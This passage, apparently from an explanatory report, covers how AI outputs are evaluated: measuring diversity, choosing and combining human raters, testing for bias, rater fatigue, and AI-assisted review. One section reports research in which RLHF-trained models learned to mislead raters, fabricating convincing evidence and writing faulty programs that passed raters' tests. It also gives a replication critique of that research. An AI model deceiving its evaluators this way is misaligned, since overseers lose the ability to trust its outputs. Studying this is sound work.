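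But imitation does not always narrow outputs. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on people's survey answers and solutions to programming problems. For each prompt, they divided the similarity of a model's outputs by the similarity of people's responses. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied. Before this training, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on the surveys. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Training on more human examples moved the ratios towards 1 from both above and below.

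This result concerns training on examples of people's writing, so it is compatible with typicality bias, which concerns training on their preferences. Skobelev and colleagues treat the narrowing caused by preferences as a separate problem that more preference data won't remove. Extra ratings would only measure the same taste more precisely. The news site would do better to train its model on summaries by many journalists, provided the summaries vary.

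A publisher that can't train its model can ask for several versions at once. In *Verbalized Sampling*, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. The probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the technique on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the original prompt, which asked for probabilities, covered 77.6% of the possibilities, while a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8%.

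### Asking people about variety

People can judge variety if they see more than one output. In *Verbalized Sampling*, raters scored pairs of texts from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Agreement was 0.87 for stories and 0.86 for jokes, but only 0.54 for poems. Agreement on quality can be much lower. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each proposal into two groups, the groups agreed on whether a proposal belonged near the top or the bottom only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These numbers come from different tasks and measures, so they don't prove that variety is easier to judge than quality. That is plausible for jokes, though, because it's easy to see when two have the same punchline.

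Judging a larger set is harder. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* that when crowdworkers rated diversity in earlier work, their agreement was low and they confused variety with quality. The researchers instead used an AI model to score sets of four sentences. Its choice of the more varied set matched the choices of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average.

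They also found that counting shared words overstates variety. In one of their examples, four rewordings of a sentence about a couple walking their dog scored as more varied than four sentences describing different situations. Measures that compare meaning ranked the two sets correctly. A publisher looking for repeated framings should therefore compare the summaries' meanings, since the agent can word the same framing in many ways.

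An AI judge of originality needs testing before anyone relies on it. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their models which of two texts was "more creative", an intact story or the same words in random order. Every model trained beyond basic text prediction failed to choose the intact story reliably, and one picked the scrambled words 87% of the time. The same models all chose the intact story reliably when asked which text was "better". Larger models may answer both questions correctly, but this test is easy enough to run on any judge.

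### When copying or sameness does harm

Copying does harm when it deprives someone of credit or income. A researcher loses citations when their method reappears under a new name, and a publisher can lose readers to a copied summary. But a weather report can reuse yesterday's stock phrases without harming anyone.

Whether sameness does harm depends on what people use the outputs for. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe it as a social dilemma in which each user benefits from AI help while writing as a whole becomes less varied. Repeated character names mostly just bore readers. Si and colleagues worry that if many people use the same systems for research proposals, they will end up exploring the same few ideas. Sameness in news summaries can also narrow public debate. If every summary about housing benefits treats them as a cost to taxpayers, readers may never learn what the articles said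 about tenants or landlords. This is a bias in how the agent treats viewpoints, even though each summary is accurate. In other cases readers need sameness, as when 20 summaries of a flood warning all tell people to leave.

### A check on 20 summaries

Suppose the news agent summarizes 20 articles about housing benefits. Each rater sees only one summary, and every summary gets 4 out of 5 for originality. The average is 4.0, so nothing looks wrong.

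To check the set, the publisher has journalists summarize the same 20 articles, in case the repeated framing comes from the reporting. Two raters then read all 40 summaries without knowing who wrote them, and label what each one presents as the main issue. After they settle their disagreements, the counts look like this:

| Main issue | Agent | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to taxpayers | 15 | 6 |
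| Hardship for tenants | 1 | 5 |
| Mistakes by staff | 1 | 4 |
| Conduct of landlords | 1 | 3 |
| Shortage of homes | 1 | 2 |
| Immigration | 1 | 0 |

The formula that Mozo Quesada and colleagues used for names also gives the chance that two summaries picked at random share a framing. The chance is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all framings, divided by *N*(*N* − 1), where *n* is the number of summaries with a given framing and *N* is the total number of summaries. For the agent, this is (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19), or 55%, since a framing that appears once adds nothing to the sum. For the journalists, it is (30 + 20 + 12 + 6 + 2) ÷ 380, or 18%, a third of the agent's figure.

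Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 20 summaries. If the agent chose the taxpayer framing 30% of the time, as the journalists did, about one batch in 23,000 would contain 15 or more such summaries. The choice of labels matters more, because nearly all the summaries would match under a label as broad as "money" and none would under very narrow labels. The raters should agree on the labels before they start and use the same ones for both sets.

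Forbidding the taxpayer framing might lead the agent to overuse another one. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the most overused names, the models began to repeat different names, many of which were not real. It worked better to have the model propose several names, keep a running count of those already used, and choose among the less common ones. This cut the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4%.

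The news agent could choose among several framings in the same way, but it needs a quality threshold. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, who trained models to write more varied stories, rewarded variety only in stories that passed such a threshold, so a model couldn't be rewarded for varied nonsense. For news, the threshold has to include accuracy. If an article says nothing about tenants, a summary about their hardship would add variety by making something up.

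## Choosing raters, combining their ratings and testing for bias

The two raters who labeled the housing summaries could settle their disagreements by talking, because they only had to decide what each summary presented as the main issue. It is harder to settle whether a summary demeans a group of people, because some raters will see a harm that others don't. The publisher therefore has to decide whom to ask and how to count the answers.

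### Who can rate

Crowd workers, hired by the task through an online platform, are the easiest raters to find in large numbers. They need no training to judge whether a summary is clear or on topic. Experts cost more, but they often see dangers that a crowd misses. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A trust-and-safety expert labeled the same conversations. The expert and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of them, mostly because the expert called a conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe (30% of all 350).

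Experts also miss some harmful content. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated images for a dataset called DIVE. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images. Of the images the new raters flagged, the trained raters had missed a larger share of the biased ones than of the violent or sexually explicit ones. The researchers didn't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the training or the backgrounds explained the gap.

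Members of a group can also notice faults that outsiders might miss. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of Indian English and five other varieties compared two versions of a chatbot's replies in their own dialect. They preferred one version in 81% of cases and the other in 4%. In their comments, they explained that the less popular version used dialect features that sounded natural from a user but wrong from an assistant.

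Users know best what they wanted from an answer. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes the PRISM dataset, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated the replies of up to four models from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each person rated only their own conversations, so the ratings can't show whether anyone else would have agreed. The researchers matched their UK and US samples to the census, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) notes that the participants as a whole were disproportionately young, white and educated.

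### How much raters' backgrounds matter

In one of the conversations that Aroyo's team collected, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot promised to be there when they got back. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe. The researchers picked the conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often groups differ this much. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, they found no clear effect of race alone, but combinations of race and gender mattered more. East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem.

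The differences were also modest for images. Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity and asked how harmful they found each image. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and never rose much above 0.50 between age groups. When raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, the gender figure fell to 0.52 and the Black–White figure to 0.53. A companion study, *Just a strange pic* (2025), found that White raters' answers to the two questions differed more than other raters' did. Asking raters only about harm to others will therefore make groups look more alike than they are.

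No group is stricter about everything. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, but toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by ethnicity or politics. These percentages come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale.

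In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analyzed eight safety datasets, including the three above, to see how much of the difference between raters their backgrounds could explain. Age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity accounted for about 5% of the variance between raters on average. Culture, which the researchers inferred from raters' countries and a worldwide survey of values, also accounted for about 5%. A rater's background is therefore of little help in predicting how strict they will be.

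But those figures measure overall strictness, and a group that is no stricter than others on average can still object strongly to particular outputs. Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four cultural groups and found that, in most of the datasets, about 10% of items would probably seem unsafe to exactly one group. With a stricter cutoff, the share fell to about 3%. One such item was a comment that attacked the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to change. All five raters from one cultural group called it harmful, and none of the eight from another did. The choice of raters therefore matters more to a publisher looking for harms it may have missed than to one that wants a typical score for clarity.

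AI models are not yet a proven substitute for raters from missing groups. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict each cultural group's verdict. On the only dataset in the test that covered all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. They were more useful for finding items on which groups were likely to disagree, and a publisher could send those items to a mixed panel of people. All four models were small, and larger ones may do better.

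### Measuring agreement

Counting how often raters give the same answer overstates how well they agree, because some matches happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two raters each judge the same ten summaries. They both flag one, both pass seven and disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Their 20 ratings include four flags and 16 passes. Two ratings drawn at random from the 20 would differ with a probability of (2 × 4 × 16) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.337. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.337, or 0.41. The raters gave matching answers 80% of the time, but alpha can vary widely for the same 80%:

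| Both flag | Both pass | Disagree | Matching answers | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the last row, the raters never flag the same summary, and they match so often only because they pass nearly everything. This is a common problem with ratings of harm, since most outputs are harmless. Alpha is also unreliable with ten summaries, because one more disagreement would change it a lot. A publisher should calculate alpha from hundreds of summaries and report the share of flags beside it.

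Agreement on harm is often low. Rastogi and colleagues report agreement of 0.24 for their images. When Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity separately among women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. People who share a background still disagree a great deal, so one or two members of a group can't represent the rest.

### What low agreement can mean

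Raters may disagree because the question is vague. For example, it may not say whether "harmful" includes offensive content. Raters' written comments usually reveal this, and agreement should rise once the publisher rewrites the question and adds examples. An "unsure" option also helps, because without it a rater who doesn't understand a cultural reference has to guess.

Careless raters also lower agreement. To find them, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who often rated a conversation in less than half, a third or a quarter of the two-minute median, and for people who gave every conversation the same label. They removed 19 of their 123 raters. According to their published counts, they removed 14 of the 61 men, five of the 62 women and none of the 22 Latino raters. The removals may have been justified, but they changed the mix of people whose views counted, so a publisher should check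 whom its filters remove.

Removing raters because they disagree with the others is riskier. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement as one warning sign, but inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. An automatic filter could remove the only raters who had noticed a harm.

A safer check is to show raters some outputs twice without telling them. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) did this with a single rater, who judged 160 different items and some hidden repeats. A rater who gives the same answer both times is probably not guessing. But one rater's consistency doesn't show that others would agree, and the researchers did not use these ratings to choose between methods.

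Raters may also disagree because they want different things, even when they are careful and understand the question. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, seven students of English or psychology read 60 pairs of AI-written stories and chose the better one in each pair, overall and on five qualities such as empathy and engagement. Across these questions, alpha averaged 0.07, and two readers agreed 53.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

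The readers did not seem careless. They kept a steady pace, and all seven agreed on a few pairs in which one story was clearly better. For six of the seven, at least one quality closely tracked their overall choices, though which one varied by reader. Some put more weight on engagement and authenticity, while others weighed several qualities more evenly. With only seven readers, these patterns are tentative, but random answers would be unlikely to produce them.

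The researchers call a majority vote under these conditions a "fragile artifact" of who happened to be on the panel. Alpha for the readers' overall choices was only 0.038, which means a second panel of seven similar readers would pick the same winner in roughly 57% of pairs. The total across all pairs was steadier, since removing any one reader changed the share of votes for either type of model by at most 4.1 percentage points. A publisher could therefore use such votes to compare two versions of its agent over many outputs, but shouldn't use them to decide which of two particular texts is better.

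### Ten raters against ninety

Suppose 100 people rate the news agent's summary of a burglary trial. The summary needlessly mentions that the defendant belongs to a small religious minority. Ten of the raters belong to that minority, and eight of them flag the summary as harmful, as do five of the other 90. Only 13% of all raters object, so a publisher that blocks summaries by **majority vote** would publish this one.

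A smaller panel would do no better. According to Aroyo and colleagues, most rating tasks use only three to five people per item. If the publisher drew five of these 100 people at random, there would be a 58% chance that the panel included nobody from the minority, and only a 1.5% chance that most of its members would flag the summary.

Majority vote is easy to explain, counts everyone equally, and prevents a few careless or hostile raters from blocking a summary. It works well when all raters can see a fault equally well, such as a summary that breaks off mid-sentence, but badly when a fault mainly affects a few people, because the outcome then depends on how many of them are on the panel. Bridging gives more weight to approval from raters who usually disagree with each other, which is one way to keep a large group from deciding alone.

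In this example, carelessness can't explain the pattern of flags, which majority voting doesn't take into account. If the 13 flags had been spread at random among the 100 raters, the chance of eight or more coming from the ten members of the minority would be less than one in a million.

Under a **group-wise threshold**, the publisher counts each group's ratings separately and acts if most of any group objects. Saakyan and colleagues used a version of this rule that accounts for small numbers of raters. They estimated the probability that a majority of a group would call an item unsafe if many more of its members rated it, starting from the assumption that every flagging rate is equally likely. This probability is 97% if eight of a group's ten raters flag the item, and practically zero if five of 90 do.

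This rule produces false alarms when groups are small. By the same method, two flags out of three give a probability of 69%, which is enough if the publisher acts whenever an objection is more likely than not. Suppose raters flag harmless summaries 10% of the time, and the publisher has eight groups of three raters each. About 20% of harmless summaries would then get at least two flags from the same group. Using ten raters per group and requiring more than half to object would reduce false alarms to about 0.1% of harmless summaries, but the publisher would need 80 raters per summary.

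A group-wise threshold could also give each group a veto over criticism of its institutions. The comment about the Catholic Church would fail the threshold, and so might an accurate summary of a report on abuse by priests. The publisher must decide which groups to count, and a person may belong to several.

The third option is to keep the **full distribution**, recording "eight of ten and five of 90" instead of a single verdict. This preserves information that may be useful for training. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. On the scale they used, toxicity fell by 0.242 when models learned from every individual rating, by 0.229 with averages, by 0.158 with majority votes and by 0.039 with only the answers on which all raters agreed. Part of the gap between the last two results may be due to the amount of data, because raters disagreed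 about 85% of the answers, leaving little to train on. An AI model measured the toxicity, and its scores matched experts' judgments 85% of the time.

Averages did nearly as well as individual ratings in that experiment, but an average would not have helped the minority in the example, since 13% is low regardless of who objects. An editor also can't tell from a distribution what to do. Using one requires the publisher to store raters' religion, ethnicity or politics, which may make people in small groups easy to identify.

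The news agent's publisher could keep the distribution and use the group-wise threshold only to decide which summaries an editor should look at. A false alarm would take up a few minutes of the editor's time but would not block a sound summary. In the burglary case, the editor would read the eight raters' explanations, see that the defendant's religion had nothing to do with the trial, and delete the mention of it. The editor could also read the objections to the summary about abuse by priests and publish it anyway.

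### Testing for bias with matched prompts

The publisher can test whether the burglary summary was part of a pattern by giving the agent prompts that differ only in the group they name, as AI Forensics did with its fictitious news stories.

For this test, the publisher makes two versions of each of 400 crime reports, one with a defendant from group A and one with a defendant from group B. The agent summarizes all 800 versions. Raters then judge the summaries in random order, without knowing the purpose of the test, and no rater sees both versions of a story. The publisher can also replace the group's name with a neutral label before the summaries are rated if the harm could only be elsewhere in the text, such as in an invented detail about the crime. It can't do this if the way a summary uses the name may be harmful.

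Suppose raters find 48 harmful summaries about group A (12%) and 32 about group B (8%). Together, 10% are harmful. A standard test divides the gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the agent treated both groups alike:

z = (0.12 − 0.08) ÷ √[0.10 × 0.90 × (1/400 + 1/400)] = 0.04 ÷ 0.0212 = 1.9.

Researchers conventionally treat a gap as statistically significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so this result falls just short. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. With the same rates but 800 summaries per group, the standard error would be 0.015 and z would be 2.7. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large less than 1% of the time.

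The smaller test doesn't show that the agent is fair. Even if the true rates were 12% and 8%, a test with 400 summaries per group would miss the difference slightly more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the publisher would need about 880 per group. The publisher should choose the number before starting. If it keeps adding summaries until z passes 1.96, it will too often find bias where there is none. If it compares 20 pairs of equally treated groups, at least one pair will probably appear to show bias by chance.

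The formula also assumes that each summary is independent evidence. Ten summaries of each of 40 stories provide less evidence than one summary of each of 400, because a single unusual story could produce ten similar faults. Even the larger test, with 800 summaries per group, can leave a wide range of uncertainty: the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one to seven percentage points. The publisher would know that the agent probably treats the groups differently, but not whether the problem is small or large.

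### Prejudice in the ratings

A matched test measures how often raters flag harm, so it can give the wrong answer if they apply different standards to different groups. Suppose 12% of summaries about group A and 8% of those about group B are harmful. If raters flag 60% of the harmful summaries about A, because they share the stereotypes, and 90% of those about B, they will flag 7.2% of all summaries about each group. The test will then show no difference between the groups, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

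Raters' prejudice can also create a difference that isn't there. If 8% of the summaries about each group are harmful, but raters also flag one in 23 of the harmless summaries about A, they will flag 12% of the summaries about A and 8% of those about B. With 800 summaries per group, z would again be 2.7, and the publisher would wrongly attribute the difference to the agent.

Researchers have found evidence of both problems. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small panels from their data and found 17 biased images that White raters would probably pass and other raters would flag. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Maarten Sap and others, which found that people and software were more likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American Language. But Homan and colleagues summarize a later study by Sap and others, which found that raters'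 backgrounds were more closely related to their ratings of anti-Black posts than to their ratings of posts in the dialect. A publisher therefore can't assume that choosing raters from different backgrounds will remove prejudice against the dialect.

Prejudice in ratings could also pass into the reward models that learn from them. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a supposedly better answer and a supposedly worse one. They then used software to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language and tested the models again. The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the dialect versions lower scores.

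The software may have caused some of this, since people who checked part of the translation method rated its output only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, paired with mainstream equivalents, six models significantly favored mainstream English and nine favored the dialect. But most of these texts were tweets and none had a prompt, so they were unlike what reward models usually score.

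Newer reward models also give mixed results. Homan and colleagues had found that effects depend on what people are rating, and *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that effects in reward models also depend on what is being scored. The models gave higher scores to words found only in the African American dialect than to words found only in standard English when each word stood alone. In full reasoning problems, they penalized the dialect by an amount that varied with the task and the model. A test on single words would have missed those penalties, so a publisher should test a reward model on the kind of text it will score. Even then, ordinary tests can miss covert prejudice against a dialect.

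This doesn't prove that the raters behind these models were prejudiced. Mire and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have seen too little of the dialect in training. The two explanations are hard to separate without preference data that identifies individual raters and includes answers with markers of race or gender. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports no known public dataset of this kind, so it used simulated raters with planted biases.

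A publisher can test its own raters more directly by taking a few hundred finished summaries and swapping only the group's name, so that half the raters see each text with group A and half see it with group B. The agent can't be responsible for any difference in the ratings, because the rest of the text is identical. If raters flag 11% of the A versions and 7% of the B versions, the 4-point gap in the main test may come entirely from the raters. This check works only for texts in which the name shouldn't change the rating, because a stereotype about one religion may be an ordinary remark about another.

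### Pay, time and disturbing material

Raters paid a flat fee earn more per hour if they hurry. Each reader of the AI-written stories received $100 for all 60 pairs. The readers' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, so the fastest earned roughly $56 an hour and the slowest $14, though nobody seems to have rushed. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session of about 50 images that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. That works out to around 44 seconds per image, which may be enough for judging a picture but not for checking a summary against its source. A publisher can time a few careful raters first and set the fee by their pace.

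Material that tests for harm can distress the people who rate it. At two minutes per conversation, Aroyo and colleagues' raters spent nearly 12 hours rating attempts to provoke a chatbot. Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt and let them decide whether to view or skip the image. They also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to sources of support. Skipping protects raters, but it could distort the results if the people an image would hurt most are the most likely to skip it. The publisher should therefore count skips by group rather than just drop them.

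Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress could change what raters prefer, and that averaging would not remove the effect if many of them worked under the same conditions. Suppose 100 raters score harm from 0 to 100, and each one's score is typically off by 20 points in a random direction. The average will typically be off by only 2 points. But if a long shift makes everyone score harm 5 points too low, the average will be about 5 points too low however many raters there are. Agreement between raters won't reveal the problem, because their scores are all too low by the same amount.

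This is a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label or moderate harmful content, and that there is less about people who compare answers. It is also unclear whether repeated exposure would make raters numb or more alert. Homan and colleagues cite a study of 17,280 raters in which those who had often seen toxic content aimed at other people were less likely to call posts toxic. That would fit numbness, but it is only a correlation, and it concerns what people had seen in their lives, not at work.

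A publisher can check for the effect by showing raters some of the same summaries early and late in a shift. If they flag 12% of these summaries in the morning and 8% in the afternoon, fatigue or exposure is changing their standards. In the matched test for bias, the publisher should mix summaries about both groups throughout the day. If raters saw all the summaries about group A in the morning and all those about group B in the afternoon, the change in standards alone would produce the 4-point gap.

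## Errors that raters miss, and whether AI assistance helps them

Fatigue may make raters miss faults, but rested raters miss many too. Two measures of raters' performance are the **catch rate**, which is the share of faulty outputs they flag, and the **false-alarm rate**, which is the share of sound outputs they flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news summaries are faulty. If raters flag 60 of the faulty summaries and 45 of the 900 sound ones, their catch rate is 60% and their false-alarm rate is 5%.

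Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the catch rate when faults are rare. These raters judge 915 of the 1,000 summaries correctly, but a rater who flagged nothing would judge 900 correctly.

### Why errors get through

Raters often lack the time to check for errors. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each debt case and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had decided in the debt collector's favor and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment.

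Raters may also lack the knowledge to see an error. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated videos. One video put the copying of a cell's DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. An AI system flagged the mistake.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users notice AI errors. It points out that true and false answers can be equally fluent and confident, so the wording of a false answer may give no warning. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive wording makes raters report even fewer errors. Blanchard and colleagues also separate three steps: a person has to suspect an answer, check it, and act on the result. Most studies they reviewed measured only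 the last step, so it is often unclear where people went wrong.

People can miss an AI model's errors because they trust the model. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with medical training answered exam questions, read an AI model's analysis and then reconsidered their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. When the model was wrong and participants had started with the right answer, they switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers coded, people deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source.

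Raters can even fail to notice that a rating form has changed their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. One rater praised a swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it listed the sun among the objects in the night sky. The page showed only one answer, so raters had to rely on memory, and some may have noticed a swap without saying so. Still, a written reason is weak evidence that a rater checked anything, which strengthens the case for requiring quotations from the source article.

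### Training that made errors harder to spot

Training on human approval can make the problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

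| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | Judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

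In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. The models barely improved at the tasks. After training, their invented evidence was more convincing and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that raters wrote. Raters spent as much time as before or slightly more, so less effort doesn't explain the lower catch rate.

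Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to repeat part of the experiment, and their findings, reported in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how typical the result is. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the passages at all, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human raters.

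*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that cutting text short is common in training, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. That defense holds for publishers whose raters never open the source. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model learns from judges who can't check its claims, but it is poor evidence about training in which judges can check them.

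### AI help on questions that AI gets wrong

An AI assistant could save raters time, but it may make the same mistakes as the system they are judging. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included answering factual questions, judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and looking for deception by AI models. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments, three per question under each of three conditions. The most common of the three answers counted as the group's answer.

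Without help, the groups were right 62.5% of the time. Accuracy was 61.7% in the second condition, where the AI model Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. It was 64.5% in the third, where the model Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in its high-confidence answers, which raters could edit.

These differences are small, but the questions people got right changed considerably with AI help. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's help. On questions that the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

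For Sonnet, the two changes almost cancel out. Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, so a gain of 7.3 points on those adds 4.8 points to overall accuracy. The loss of 16.1 points on the other 34.7% subtracts 5.6. But the loss matters more to a publisher, because raters add something the AI couldn't supply alone only when they correct it. The share of all questions on which people corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to 7.1%.

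AI help was most useful where people did badly and the AI did well. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on Diff-Aware, a set of 120 questions about bias and fairness. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because the assistant couldn't search the web. When raters checked detailed plans for AI agents, they caught 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, although help also reduced false alarms about safe plans.

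Offering raters alternatives did not make them more critical. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of the smaller answers itself.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so they do not prove that the help caused the changes. Each kind of help also used a different model, so we cannot tell whether the method or the model mattered more. Keeping human and AI answers separate and then choosing between them automatically did not improve accuracy either. A perfect choice between unaided people and Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, but the best automatic rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of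 the two sources.

### AI help with documents to check

Worledge and colleagues had more success with an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which are rulings for a plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Each case had about 55 pages of filings. For every legal requirement, the assistant searched the filings, extracted quotations, discarded any it could not find in the original text, and then recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Reviewers could open the page each quotation came from.

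The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. The students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, a relative gain of 6.0%, and worked 25.9% faster. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt, and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still in time.

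Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures for the last-payment requirement imply that the false-alarm rate fell from about 24% to 13%, while the number of defects caught rose from 29 to 31 out of 32. Detection improved most for requests that asked for more money than the original complaint, where the number of defects caught rose from 11 to 17 out of 18. For the other requirements, the number caught changed by two at most. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the assistant saved time and prevented wrongful rejections, but weaker evidence that it helped people find defects.

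In the court task, unlike most of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the answer was somewhere in the files, and a reviewer could confirm a quotation faster than they could find it. The assistant was also more accurate. It was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, whereas Shi and colleagues had chosen tasks because they were hard for AI models. A more accurate assistant makes fewer mistakes for people to copy, so the citations can't account for all of the benefit. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

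Other research supports the use of citations. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that AI can make mistakes have little effect, but descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and others, whose raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict.

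The news agent's publisher could follow this advice by placing the closest passage from the article beside each claim in the summary and letting the rater judge the claim. This would help raters catch unsupported statements but not omissions, because a summary that leaves out a fact contains no claim to match with the missing passage.

### Learning when not to trust an assistant

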